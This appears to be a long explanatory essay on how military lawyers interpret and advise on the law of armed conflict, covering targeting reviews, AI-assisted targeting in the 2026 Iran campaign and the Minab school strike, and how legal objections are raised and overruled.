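Modirzadeh, who founded Harvard Law School's programme on international law and armed conflict, studied how a group of these lawyers is using that influence. She read their articles and speeches, along with military doctrine and planning documents, and held long conversations with current and former legal advisers from the United States and allied forces. In describing her sources, she does not say how many people she spoke to, so the study is better evidence of what the lawyers argue than of how many of their colleagues agree.

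The lawyers are preparing for "large-scale combat operations", meaning war against an enemy of similar strength, above all China. Their central text is a 2021 article by Lieutenant General Charles Pede, then the Army's Judge Advocate General, and Colonel Peter Hayden. An Army study had listed seventeen gaps in the force's readiness for such a war. Pede and Hayden added an eighteenth, the gap between what the law requires and the stricter rules that soldiers and the public believe it contains. They traced it to twenty years of fighting insurgents, when American forces controlled the air and often had time to watch a target for days. Commanders accepted stricter limits than the law required because killing civilians would turn the population against them.

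Pede and Hayden feared that the same habits would be disastrous against China. Jason Young, an Army lawyer at a training centre in Europe, reported that brigades routinely lost most of their combat power in exercises because they mistook the policies of past wars for legal duties. Pede urged military lawyers to "flood the zone" with publications to correct both the Army's and the public's view of the law.

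A 2025 article by Lieutenant Generals Milford Beagle and Joseph Berger and Lieutenant Colonel Jack Einhorn describes a fictional Major Casey, who has to decide whether to strike enemy weapons in what look like apartment buildings. He has the authority to approve the strike and believes it is lawful, although it might kill tens of civilians or even a hundred. He wants to ask his judge advocate, but the judge advocate is out of reach and the division's command post has been offline for four hours. He hesitates, partly because he remembers the criticism of earlier strikes in Afghanistan. The article is meant to give officers like Casey the confidence to act. Berger was the Army's Judge Advocate General until February 2025, so the lawyers whom Hegseth dismissed as "roadblocks" included one who wanted commanders to be more ready to use lethal force.

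Modirzadeh finds that these lawyers accept the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions but treat the legal minimum as all that anyone may expect. They want junior officers to identify targets on less information, often without a lawyer. They regard many warnings and layers of review as unworkable in a fast war. She believes they act in good faith, and she found no attempt to weaken the bans on torture or sexual violence. She declines to say which legal reading is correct.

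She nonetheless concludes that the proposed readings would permit far more death and destruction than those of many other states and the ICRC. She objects that the lawyers count national survival as part of the military advantage from an attack. Almost any number of civilian deaths could then seem proportionate. Counting survival also brings the reasons for fighting a war into rules that are supposed to apply equally to both sides.

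She also objects that some of the writers stretch the rule against judging an attack by its outcome and treat the results as irrelevant. If a type of bomb kills more civilians than expected on Monday, the commander has to account for that when planning Tuesday's precautions.

The same writers doubt that outsiders can judge an attack at all. Brian Cox, a former military lawyer, dismissed a letter from two members of Congress about the *Law of War Manual* partly because they had no military experience. Modirzadeh offers as a counterexample the American drone strike in Kabul in August 2021, which killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The military first said that the car it hit carried explosives. Reporters from the *New York Times* found evidence that the car held water containers, and the Pentagon later admitted the mistake and credited their work. Modirzadeh expects fewer such corrections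 if the new approach prevails, though she acknowledges that this part of her study is a prediction.

Modirzadeh paraphrases the reply she got from military lawyers in the United States and allied countries as "calm down". They say they are only separating law from policy, and they remind her that during the Obama years she warned against confusing the two. Some add that every generation of military lawyers has this debate, and that it would be unconscionable to send troops into a war against an equally powerful enemy under rules that keep them from winning. Modirzadeh answers that the arguments may be old, but the armed forces are now building them into doctrine, command training and legal education.

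The lawyers are right about approval thresholds and other limits that began as policy. An adviser who presents these as IHL misinforms the commander. The reply is much weaker in the case of the man on the ridge, because how much doubt protects him depends on what the law means, and the treaty does not plainly answer that. A low standard of certainty is only one possible reading, even if it is called a return to basics.

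These lawyers do not control every level, either. The manual's 2023 revision went against the wishes of several of them. Hegseth's moves in 2025 to close the Pentagon's offices for reducing civilian harm favoured their side, but those moves removed policy and left the manual's presumption in place. Modirzadeh suggests that the new leadership may take the lawyers' criticism of IHL further than the lawyers intended.

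### Who should do the interpreting

Military lawyers have practical knowledge that ministries lack. Whether a second look at a ridge is feasible depends on which drone is overhead, how long it can stay and what the enemy can do in the meantime. Judge advocates train in these matters and work beside the people who know the answers. They also share schools, manuals and a technical chain, so two brigades are more likely to receive the same advice. François Sénéchaud of the ICRC told the Oslo seminar that soldiers use a manual effectively only if they feel it is theirs, which is harder to achieve when the text comes from another ministry.

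The main argument against giving military lawyers this role is that an armed force has an interest in its own freedom of action. Baker and colleagues answer that a judge advocate's oath is to the law, not to a service or a command. An oath may stop a lawyer from approving what is plainly illegal, but it helps less in choosing between two defensible readings when every colleague prefers the looser one. Pede and Hayden want to preserve what they call "legal maneuver space", a term that already describes the law from the commander's point of view.

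Secrecy makes this harder to correct. Outsiders often cannot see the intelligence behind a strike, and some military lawyers give this as a reason to disregard them. Courts seldom provide a check. In 2010 an American appeals court refused to hear a case brought by the owners of a Sudanese medicine factory that US missiles had destroyed, because it treated the decision to attack as a political question. International tribunals apply an outside standard, asking what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected, but they hear very few such cases. Judges may also treat a military manual as evidence of customary law, so a reading that military lawyers wrote for their own force can influence the standard that courts apply to others.

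Moving the work to ministries would help by bringing in a second group with different interests, but it would not make the work neutral. Diplomats have alliances to protect, and the Justice Department's lawyers serve the president.

The Nordic countries have debated this choice. None had a full national manual at the time of the Oslo seminar. In his foreword to Hayashi's volume, Morten Bergsmo recalls that some officials doubted manuals were useful. Others worried about how far the armed forces should regulate themselves, and asked whether military lawyers or the foreign and justice ministries should set out the state's obligations. Bergsmo adds that Nordic troops had been involved in few publicised scandals, which may have made the matter seem less pressing.

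Hayashi argues that without a manual, advisers and soldiers often have no considered instruction on crucial points. The military lawyer on the spot then has to interpret the law, with less time and no ministry involved. Göran Melander, a Swedish scholar, set out the case for a joint Nordic manual. He said it would save money and suit states with similar treaty obligations, but noted that only some of them belonged to NATO. That obstacle disappeared when Finland joined in 2023 and Sweden in 2024. By then Norway and Denmark had issued their own manuals, in 2013 and 2016.

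Hayashi's checklist for new manuals leaves each state to decide who writes the manual, but asks whether ministries outside defence will be consulted and whether the drafters include people with operational experience. Dividing the work between those ministries and military lawyers would meet the strongest objections to giving it to either alone. The ministries would decide and publish how much doubt about whether a person is a lawful target is enough to protect him from attack, and military lawyers would work out what a patrol has to check before it fires.

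## Giving legal advice on an attack, step by step

Legal advisers receive proposed attacks through the targeting cell, the staff who select and check targets and propose them to the commander who approves attacks. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) divides American targeting into six phases, which can overlap: the commander's guidance, target development, weapons analysis, the commander's decision, the mission, and the assessment afterwards. The staff judge advocate advises on both recommendations and decisions about targets. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Legal Support to Joint Operations* (2018) requires legal advisers to be available to commanders and targeting staff at all levels.

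In a hypothetical example, an enemy brigade has set up its command post on the second floor of an apartment block. Option A is a daytime strike with a large bomb, which planners expect to kill 8 civilians. Option B is a night strike with a smaller munition, which they expect to kill 2 civilians for a similar military advantage. The local commander may approve attacks with up to 5 expected civilian deaths, and anything above that goes to a higher headquarters.

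### Nominating and validating the target

The lawyer's work begins before anyone proposes attacking the block. The joint commander issues guidance on which targets have priority, how the force must identify them, and which subordinates may validate them. A lawyer who reads the draft guidance can ask whether the identification criteria are strict enough for a city. Any change at this stage will apply to every later attack. British forces also have a targeting directive that lists the approved kinds of target. If enemy headquarters are not on the list, the commander has to ask for a change of policy.

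The analyst who nominates the block as a target opens an electronic folder for intelligence, plans and legal information about it. Here the folder holds satellite images, intercepted radio traffic and a sketch of the building. The lawyer asks whether the brigade's staff are still in the building, who else uses it, and how old the newest image is. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that without access to the relevant information, "legal advice is likely to be wrong".

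The cell also checks the no-strike list, which records hospitals, schools, embassies and other places that the law or the rules of engagement protect. If a kindergarten has opened on the ground floor, the lawyer can ask the cell to add it. The list is only a first check, because an ordinary apartment block full of civilians may not be on it.

Intelligence agencies can then vet the target by checking what the building is and how certain that identification is. Vetting is optional in American doctrine, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff reserve it for targets with a high risk of misidentification or a possible civilian use, because vetting everything would overload the agencies. The apartment block is an obvious candidate. The agencies' doubts do not bind the commander, but the lawyer can advise that ignoring them would fall short of the duty to verify the target.

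Validation is the step with the most explicit legal test. A board or similar body confirms that the target fits the commander's guidance and complies with the law of war and the rules of engagement. The lawyer can advise that the block is a lawful target, that it is not, or that the folder contains too little information to tell. If the headquarters' form has a line for the lawyer's signature, signing it records the advice but does not authorise the attack.

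A validated target goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if the force may attack it only under certain conditions. For the apartment block, the conditions could be attacking at night and using the smaller munition. The headquarters that sets a restriction can normally lift it, so the lawyer should record that the law requires these conditions. Otherwise a later planner may mistake them for a preference.

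Planners may resist a lawyer who wants to take the block off the target list altogether. The Joint Chiefs caution commanders that removing one target can make the rest of the list ineffective, since a plan to paralyse the brigade may depend on hitting its command post and its radio relays together.

### Estimating the harm

In the third phase, specialists match weapons to the target and estimate the effects, including harm to civilians. The lawyer sees the estimate for each option and asks what it is based on.

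The estimate of civilian deaths is lower for a night attack with the smaller munition because the families on the upper floors have fled, the street market outside is crowded by day, and the smaller munition would wreck the command post's rooms without bringing down the building. A night attack on an apartment block might otherwise be expected to kill more people, since they usually sleep at home. If the cell had simply assumed that residents go elsewhere at night, the lawyer should have sent the estimate back.

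The lawyer can suggest another way to carry out the attack but does not calculate blast effects or choose the bomb. The UK Ministry of Defence expects its lawyers to warn against potentially illegal options and to point out lawful alternatives as "operational suggestions". Option B could have started with a lawyer asking whether the strike had to take place while the market was open.

### Choosing between the two options

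| Question | Option A: day, 8 deaths | Option B: night, 2 deaths | Law or policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the command post a military objective? | Yes | Yes | Law |
| Is there a feasible, less harmful way to gain a similar advantage? | Yes, Option B | None that the cell has found | Law |
| Are the expected deaths excessive? | No need to decide | Depends on the advantage | Law |
| May the local commander approve it? | No | Yes | Policy |

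The duty to take precautions rules out Option A. If the commander can gain a similar advantage with six fewer deaths, and Option B is feasible, choosing A would be unlawful even if eight deaths were not excessive. Sending A to a higher headquarters would not help, because the general there has the same duty.

The choice between A and B depends largely on whether they offer a similar advantage. If the command post is directing an assault that will be over by dusk, a night strike would come too late to affect it. Or suppose the smaller munition has a 40% chance of destroying the command post and the larger one has a 90% chance. In either case B may no longer be a substitute for A, and the commander would have to judge whether A's 8 expected deaths are excessive. Even if A were lawful, the local commander could not approve it.

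Proportionality also applies to Option B. If the command post controls several thousand troops in an ongoing battle, many lawyers would accept 2 expected civilian deaths. If the brigade's staff left yesterday and only two clerks and a spare radio remain, the same 2 deaths could well be excessive. A fixed ratio of civilian deaths to command posts would give the same answer in both cases. The law also requires the commander to consider injuries and damage to homes, which a count of deaths leaves out. Experts disagree about how much civilian harm is excessive for a given military advantage.

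The limit of 5 only determines who may approve the attack. If the force raised it to 10, the local commander would have the authority to approve Option A, but A would still be unlawful while B was available. B is not lawful merely because 2 is less than 5. According to the Joint Chiefs, a numerical process or casualty estimate is not enough on its own to decide whether to strike or refer the decision upwards. In the American system, targets that exceed a theatre's criteria go to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

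The lawyer should tell the commander whether a limit comes from law or policy. A commander told only "You may not approve this" may not know whether to ask a general for approval or whether the law forbids anyone to order the attack.

### The decision, the strike and the aftermath

The commander receives a prioritised list of targets for approval. A British target clearance board must include at least a qualified targeting specialist, a legal adviser and a policy adviser. The advisers should attend in person but may exceptionally join remotely. The lawyer explains why the block is a lawful target, why A is not an acceptable option, and what would make B unlawful. Under American doctrine, the intelligence agencies get another chance to raise concerns if a long time has passed since validation.

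The commander then approves Option B. A British lawyer keeps a record of the advice, which may be only a notebook entry, as part of the audit trail for the decision. If an American aircraft flies the mission from a British base, or a British tanker refuels it, a UK board must also approve the pre-planned attack. British personnel apply the most restrictive criteria if the coalition's rules conflict with their own.

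The duty to take precautions continues after approval. If the drone overhead shows a wedding party in the courtyard that night, the estimate of 2 deaths no longer holds. The lawyer may advise the operations centre to delay, and whoever controls the strike must call it off if the expected harm has become excessive. The orders therefore need to specify which changes should make the crew stop.

After the strike, the staff assess whether it destroyed the command post and whether they need to attack again. A second attack needs a fresh legal assessment because rescuers may now be in the building. British legal advisers help to track reports of civilian casualties, judge their credibility, and investigate them. If the bomb killed 6 civilians instead of the estimated 2, the cell has to find out why before it relies on the same kind of estimate again.

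### When the target appears with minutes to spare

The procedure above is called deliberate targeting in American doctrine. Dynamic targeting is for targets that appear too late to be included in the current plan. Suppose a drone tracks three senior enemy officers to the same apartment block at 14:10, and an intercepted call suggests that they will leave at 14:25.

The lawyer now has live video, a location, the no-strike list and a rough estimate of the harm. The cell has no time for vetting by the intelligence agencies or for comparing several days of images. Option B is also no longer available, because the officers will have left by nightfall and the aircraft overhead can drop only what it is already carrying. The lawyer may also have no time to consult a more senior lawyer. If the rough estimate is 8 deaths, a higher headquarters has to approve the strike before 14:25, or the local commander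 must let the officers go.

The legal rules are the same at 14:10 as they were during the planned attack, but fewer precautions are feasible. British forces need neither a clearance board nor a formal damage estimate in what the UK Ministry of Defence calls combat engagements, but they must still consider verifying the target and keeping harm to civilians low. Under American doctrine, the file on a dynamic target may be less detailed, but it must contain enough intelligence to meet the legal requirements. A lawyer who cannot tell who else is in the building can advise the commander to wait, even if this means losing the target.

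Earlier work can save some of this time. If the cell already has a folder on the block, the lawyer can concentrate on what has changed. If there are already clear identification criteria, the lawyer and the commander don't have to invent a standard while the officers are walking to their car.

### How many minutes each target gets

A headquarters can also run short of time on planned targets if it has too many. Two lawyers who each work a 12-hour shift have 1,440 minutes a day between them. With 80 targets, they can spend 18 minutes on each, which is enough to read a short folder, question the analyst and write a note. With 800 targets, they have 108 seconds for each. Both figures assume that the lawyers spend no time on meals, meetings or handovers.

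Giving each of the 800 targets 18 minutes would take 240 hours of work, or 20 lawyers on 12-hour shifts. The two lawyers could instead sort the targets, passing the 700 that look routine at a minute each, which would leave 7.4 minutes for each of the other 100. This works only if the dangerous mistakes are among the targets that look difficult.

Lawyers are scarce, and doctrine allows for this. British doctrine reproduces a NATO directive that the legal adviser must attend or be represented at "every planning cell and working group", but adds a footnote limiting this to what operational circumstances and legal resources permit.

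### AI and the pace of the Iran campaign

The American campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, was closer to the 800 targets than to the 80. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter summary of a Bloomberg investigation. Shoker and Dorsey, in *Testing the Limits*, count more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, or about 342 a day. Two lawyers reviewing each day's targets would have had 86 seconds per target on the first day and 4.2 minutes on an average day.

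Those times only give a sense of scale. The available reports do not include how many lawyers reviewed targets. The staff may have developed and checked many targets before the war, so the number of strikes in a day can differ greatly from the number of legal reviews.

AI's role is best established for the Maven Smart System, targeting software made by Palantir. In March 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described how it was used in Iran, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. It identified the unit best placed to strike a target and generated plans of attack, including the munitions to use. It could therefore influence the options a lawyer saw, including whether any used a smaller munition.

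The role of Claude, the language model made by Anthropic, is less certain. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command, the American military headquarters for the Middle East, used Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. The Decoder relays a claim that Claude, working within Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. But Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon* cites a source close to Anthropic who said Claude did not draw up target lists. Both accounts could be true if Claude picked and ranked entries from an existing database, since that could be described as suggesting targets without drawing up the list. None of these reports describes Claude or Maven as giving legal advice.

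Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Dorsey, a scholar of international law, argue that this pace leaves people too little time to verify targets and take precautions, even if they formally approve every strike. They cite reports from the war in Gaza that some Israeli soldiers had 20 seconds to validate a target. Those soldiers were not conducting legal reviews, but they had less than a fifth of the 108 seconds in the example above.

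AI can also speed up checks that protect civilians. The Pentagon reported that its tools cut the time to validate information about the civilian surroundings by 97% in an Army exercise. At that rate, a one-hour check would take 1.8 minutes. Shoker and Dorsey object that a faster check is not necessarily more accurate. They also note that the Pentagon centre that developed the tools shrank from about 40 people to nine during 2025.

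Congress held a hearing on the subject on 16 September 2026. The notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that they warned human approval might not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control. The time spent on each target supports their concern, but the witness list included no Pentagon official who could explain how the reviews in Iran had worked. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) was still proposing questions about AI targeting for members to ask the Pentagon.

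### The Minab school strike

On the first morning of the campaign, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Counts of the dead, most of them children, range from about 150 to 182, the figure reported by Iranian state media. President Trump blamed Iran without giving evidence. ProPublica reports that the investigative group Bellingcat then authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school, and that the United States was the only party to the conflict known to have Tomahawks. A preliminary American assessment found the United States at fault and led to a formal investigation, according to Michigan Public (2026).

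The school building had once been part of a military compound. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that it had been fenced off from the base at some point between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers near it were gone, and it had three public entrances and a sports field painted on the asphalt. People briefed on the preliminary findings told the newspaper that the Defense Intelligence Agency had still labelled the building a military target when it passed the data to Centcom.

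One analyst had noticed the changes by 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main intelligence database. Bloomberg's account of the unpublished internal review, as summarised by Erfan, lists this outdated intelligence as one of three failures. The second was that the Pentagon had cut its staff for reducing civilian harm by about 90%, leaving one of the ten people on Centcom's team. Nobody from that staff reviewed the site. The third was relying too much on AI under time pressure, so Erfan's headline goes further than the findings by blaming AI alone.

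The data already labelled the school wrongly, so these reports do not show that an AI model mistook it for a military building. The alleged failure is that people, reportedly including some at Centcom, expected the Maven software to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Staff were using Maven to do in minutes what had once taken hours. This would be a case of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying its deficiencies, and that there was no evidence its software had been at fault. After the strike, Palantir added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. This suggests that users needed a check they did not have, though it does not prove that the old software malfunctioned.

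Several commentators place the main responsibility elsewhere. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, compares Minab with earlier American errors, including a 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI may not have created the faulty intelligence but can amplify existing failures by changing the conditions under which people make judgments. Both points fit what is known. The error went uncorrected through years of peacetime, when nobody had to process 1,000 targets in a day, and the pace of the campaign then made it harder to catch.

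Less is known about the legal review. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who said that Minab was probably a deliberate target, on a list that military lawyers could scrutinize, with a human review 24 to 48 hours before the strike. This suggests that lawyers could have examined the target, but not that any did. The Decoder reports that it is also unclear whether anyone carried out the optional vetting.

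A lawyer could have approved the file in good faith. If the file labelled the building as military, nothing would have marked it as a difficult case, and lawyers sorting targets might have put it among the 700 routine ones. An estimate of civilian harm based on the same label could have missed the pupils inside. The most useful questions would have been how old the newest image was and whether anyone had compared it with earlier ones. A lawyer can ask both in 108 seconds, but an analyst would probably need longer to answer them.

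The time available also affects whether the United States met its duty to verify the target. In a dynamic strike, there may not be time to compare years of satellite images. But Minab was a fixed site, apparently on a list before the attack, and publicly available images showed a school, so a check seems to have been feasible. Failing to check could breach the duty even if everyone involved believed they were attacking a naval base, although a war crime would require proof of intent.

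The investigation might settle some of this. Its findings reached Centcom in April, but officials wanted to examine the failures further, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the document would not be published until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. The published accounts do not show whether a lawyer opened the file on the school, what images it contained, or whether anyone objected to the strike.

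## Raising, recording and overruling a legal objection

If a lawyer had objected to the strike on the school in Minab, the public might well not know about it. A legal objection is a legal adviser's stated view that a planned or ordered act is unlawful. American and British rules give a military lawyer several ways to raise an objection, but few of those rules require anyone to write it down. In 2003 senior American military lawyers opposed harsh interrogation methods in signed memos, which the public could read two years later. In August 2025 the senior lawyer at US Southern Command, which runs American operations in most of Latin America, reportedly objected to planned strikes on suspected drug boats, but no text of that objection has been made public.

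### The steps of an objection

Suppose the commander in the apartment-block example prefers Option A, the daytime strike, even though the night strike would kill six fewer people for a similar military advantage. The lawyer believes Option A is unlawful and can take the steps below, roughly in this order.

| Step | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Oral advice | Professional rules require candour | Doctrine requires a lawyer on the target clearance board |
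| Written advice | Mostly custom | Doctrine expects a record, if only in a notebook |
| Entry in the log or strike file | Local procedure | Part of the audit trail that doctrine expects |
| Referral to a senior lawyer | A statutory right, sometimes a professional duty | Doctrine and custom |
| Referral to a higher commander | Custom, unless approval limits require it | Custom, unless approval limits require it |
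| Report of a suspected violation | Required of all personnel | Commanding officers must alert the service police |
| Refusal | Required if the order is manifestly unlawful | Required if the order is manifestly unlawful |
| Resignation | By request, which the service can deny | By request, usually with a notice period |

A lawyer who objects first tells the commander, usually in the operations centre or at the meeting that clears targets. No rule prescribes the wording, so the commander may later remember the objection as a suggestion. "A is unlawful" is much harder to misunderstand than "I would prefer B", which a commander can reasonably treat as policy advice.

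If the commander persists, the lawyer can send an email or a short memo with the facts, the rule and the conclusion, to record what the lawyer knew and when. An entry in the operations log, a headquarters' running record of events and decisions, takes less time. An entry such as "14:12, legal advises against A" would prove that the lawyer objected, but it wouldn't explain why.

The lawyer can also consult a more senior lawyer through the technical chain. For a British lawyer, this may be someone on the legal staff at the Permanent Joint Headquarters near London, which commands most British operations overseas. A senior lawyer who agrees can brief the higher commander, who can order the local commander to choose B. Neither an American nor a British lawyer can suspend the attack while the senior lawyers and commanders confer. If the target will leave in 15 minutes, the objection may not reach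 anyone senior in time.

The duties become firmer after a strike. The Pentagon's directive on the law of war requires all personnel to report incidents that may involve a war crime. They can report to a judge advocate, the military police or an inspector general instead of their commander. In Britain, the Armed Forces Act 2006 requires a commanding officer who learns of a possible war crime to make sure the service police know.

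A lawyer can also refuse to help, for example by declining to draft an order. Both countries punish disobedience only if the order disobeyed was lawful, but a court-martial may later find that it was. Resignation is easier for civilians. Elizabeth Wilmshurst, deputy legal adviser at the British Foreign Office, resigned in March 2003 because she considered the invasion of Iraq unlawful. Her reasons became public two years later.

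### Who may read the record

Commanders, lawyers and military investigators with the right clearance can normally read a written objection if they need it for their work. Members of Congress can ask for it but often have to bargain with the executive branch. Classification and legal privilege, a client's right to keep its lawyers' advice confidential, restrict everyone else's access. The privilege belongs to the government, so a lawyer accused of approving an illegal strike may not be free to publish the memo in which they opposed it.

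British freedom of information law also exempts privileged advice, but officials must weigh the public interest in releasing it. Public inquiries can obtain far more. In March 2003 Lieutenant Colonel Nicholas Mercer, the senior lawyer of the British division that had invaded Iraq, saw hooded prisoners in stress positions and objected in writing. The division's commander banned hooding, but without a clear written order the ban spread largely by word of mouth and did not reach every unit that arrived later. That September, Baha Mousa, an Iraqi hotel receptionist, died after British soldiers had hooded and beaten him. In 2011 the public inquiry into his death set out the history of Mercer's objection.

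### The duty to the client

An American staff judge advocate's client is legally the armed service, though commanders tend to think of the judge advocate as their own lawyer. The exception is when a judge advocate represents an individual, for example at a court-martial. Just Security's *Professional Responsibility and the Boat Strikes* notes that this affects the duties of loyalty and confidentiality. Although a defence lawyer would ordinarily betray a client by reporting the client's plans to the client's superior, a brigade lawyer who tells the division's lawyer about Option A is serving the client, which is the Army.

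When an official plans something illegal that could harm the Army, the Army's professional rules allow the lawyer to ask the official to reconsider, suggest a second legal opinion, or take the matter to more senior lawyers. British service lawyers similarly have two sets of duties. They serve the Crown, but most are also solicitors or barristers and answer to a civilian regulator for their professional conduct.

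An Army lawyer must not help a client do something that the lawyer "knows" is criminal. This standard is hard to apply when a higher office has concluded that the act is not criminal, and harder still if that office will not share its reasoning. According to Just Security, the lawyer may formally ask to see the office's analysis and nobody should treat the request as irregular, though the office has no duty to grant it.

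The rules on withdrawal use a lower standard. A lawyer may ask to withdraw if the client persists in conduct that the lawyer "reasonably believes" is criminal. Just Security argues that this standard should also govern whether a lawyer may assist the client, because the lawyer could be helping to commit a crime. But competent authority can order an Army lawyer to continue. The lawyer can then only appeal to another authority or ask to leave the service.

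Junior Army lawyers do not break the service's professional rules if they follow a supervising lawyer's reasonable answer to an arguable question of professional duty. The Navy's rule also requires that answer to be in writing, which gives the junior lawyer a record to produce later. An Army lawyer can ask the service's Professional Conduct Council for an opinion, but must send the request through their own supervisors. The council's written opinions are public, which makes it awkward to ask about a classified operation.

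Commanders or senior officials may also narrow the question they put to the lawyer. A lawyer told to assume that an armed conflict exists can give correct advice on choosing targets even if the whole operation is unlawful. Just Security raises the question of whether this happened with the boat strikes. Under the Army's rules, the lawyer must tell the client about such limits at the earliest opportunity, and Just Security recommends doing so in writing. It also warns that others will later take a lawyer's silence for acceptance.

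### What it means to overrule a lawyer

If the commander rejects the advice and orders Option A, the commander is responsible for it, and the rejected advice becomes evidence of what the commander knew. The lawyer is not responsible merely for being overruled, but Just Security warns that a lawyer who stays on the planning staff and works on orders for an illegal operation could in theory become an accomplice.

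A senior lawyer can replace a junior lawyer's opinion with a different one. The commander then has legal approval for Option A, which could support a defence of good faith if the advice was not plainly wrong. The senior lawyer is responsible for the quality of the new opinion, and the commander remains responsible for the attack. The only remaining record of the junior lawyer's dissent may be an email.

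The opinions of the US Office of Legal Counsel bind the executive branch, so a single opinion can settle a legal question for every military lawyer. Britain's nearest equivalent is the Attorney General, whose advice government departments treat as authoritative. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the head of the British armed forces, Admiral Michael Boyce, insisted on a clear assurance from the government that the war was legal.

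An OLC opinion also makes prosecution less likely, since the Justice Department would have to charge someone for relying on the department's own advice. The opinion does not bind foreign courts, and a later administration can withdraw it. A soldier can still face court-martial for obeying a manifestly unlawful order. *How to Choose Which Military Members to Hold Accountable* (Maurer, 2026), by a retired judge advocate, discusses how a future administration could decide whom to prosecute for the boat strikes. The main difficulty is that responsibility is spread over many people, most of whom could point to someone else's legal approval.

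### The interrogation memos of 2003

In October 2002, American commanders at the Guantánamo Bay prison asked for permission to use harsher interrogation methods. Lawyers for the armed services raised concerns in writing the next month, and the legal adviser to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff began a wider review. The chairman stopped that review at the request of William Haynes, the Pentagon's general counsel, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's 2008 inquiry. Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld approved many of the methods in December.

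Alberto Mora, the Navy's civilian general counsel, objected to Haynes in person several times without result. On 15 January 2003, Mora gave Haynes a draft memo calling the methods unlawful and told him he would sign it that afternoon unless Rumsfeld suspended them. Rumsfeld suspended them the same day. Mora's arguments had not changed since the earlier meetings, so the prospect of a signed record probably led to the suspension.

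Rumsfeld then set up a working group of Pentagon lawyers under Mary Walker, the Air Force's general counsel, to recommend which methods to allow. The group had to treat as controlling an opinion that John Yoo was drafting at the OLC. Yoo argued that several federal criminal laws, including those on assault and torture, did not apply to military interrogators questioning enemy combatants abroad on the president's authority.

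The uniformed lawyers objected in memos written between 5 February and 13 March 2003. Major General Jack Rives, the Air Force's second most senior military lawyer, warned that some of the methods appeared to violate American criminal law and military law, and could expose interrogators to prosecution at home or abroad. He added that the methods might lead to worse treatment of captured Americans. Major General Thomas Romig, the Army's Judge Advocate General, doubted that any court would accept the broad defence of necessity that the OLC relied on.

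Rear Admiral Michael Lohr, the Navy's Judge Advocate General, asked whether the public would think the government had lost sight of American values even if the methods were technically legal. Brigadier General Kevin Sandkuhler, the top Marine Corps lawyer, pointed out that the OLC did not represent the services and that its opinion therefore reflected little concern for the people who would have to carry out the interrogations.

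The memos did not change the working group's legal analysis. Yoo signed the opinion on 14 March, and the group's final report of 4 April followed it. The Senate inquiry found that several lawyers who had objected did not know the report had been completed. They learned of it in 2004, after photographs of abuse at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq became public.

The objectors had more success on the methods themselves. The group had examined 35, including slapping, sleep deprivation and the removal of clothing. On 16 April Rumsfeld approved 24, most of them already in the Army's interrogation manual, and left out the harshest. The memos may have contributed, but Mora and others were also pressing for limits, so their effects are hard to separate. In December 2003 Jack Goldsmith, the new head of the OLC, told the Pentagon to stop relying on Yoo's opinion.

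The Pentagon released the working group's report in June 2004, without the lawyers' memos. Senator Lindsey Graham, a reserve military lawyer, put the memos into the Congressional Record in July 2005. The government released Yoo's opinion in April 2008, after a lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Readers could then compare the memos with the opinion and see that the military lawyers had identified its main weaknesses before Yoo signed it.

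No senior official faced prosecution for approving the methods. In the Detainee Treatment Act of 2005, Congress made good-faith reliance on legal advice an important factor in the defence of interrogators who faced charges. The opinion the military lawyers had attacked could therefore help protect people who had acted on it.

### The reported objection to the boat strikes

On 25 July 2025, President Trump authorised military force against foreign criminal groups designated as terrorist organisations. Hegseth ordered the strikes on 5 August, according to the timeline in *Opinion & Order* (Engelmayer, 2026), a federal judge's ruling in a lawsuit over their legal basis. The order reportedly did not require the military to identify any individual before an attack. The first strike, on 2 September, killed 11 people.

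NBC News reported in November 2025, citing unnamed sources, that Marine Colonel Paul Meagher, the staff judge advocate of Southern Command, had raised legal concerns in August about the planned operations. Common Dreams, relaying NBC's account, says Meagher was "swiftly pushed aside". The Independent adds that such operations usually go ahead on the basis of the staff judge advocate's opinion, but that higher officials can overrule it.

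The Wall Street Journal had reported in the autumn that others at the Pentagon were worried too. According to the part quoted in Raw Story's *Trump Pentagon's own lawyers raise alarms about alleged drug boat bombings*, they were concerned about both the justification for the strikes and the legal risk to the personnel involved. Some career military lawyers had put their views in writing.

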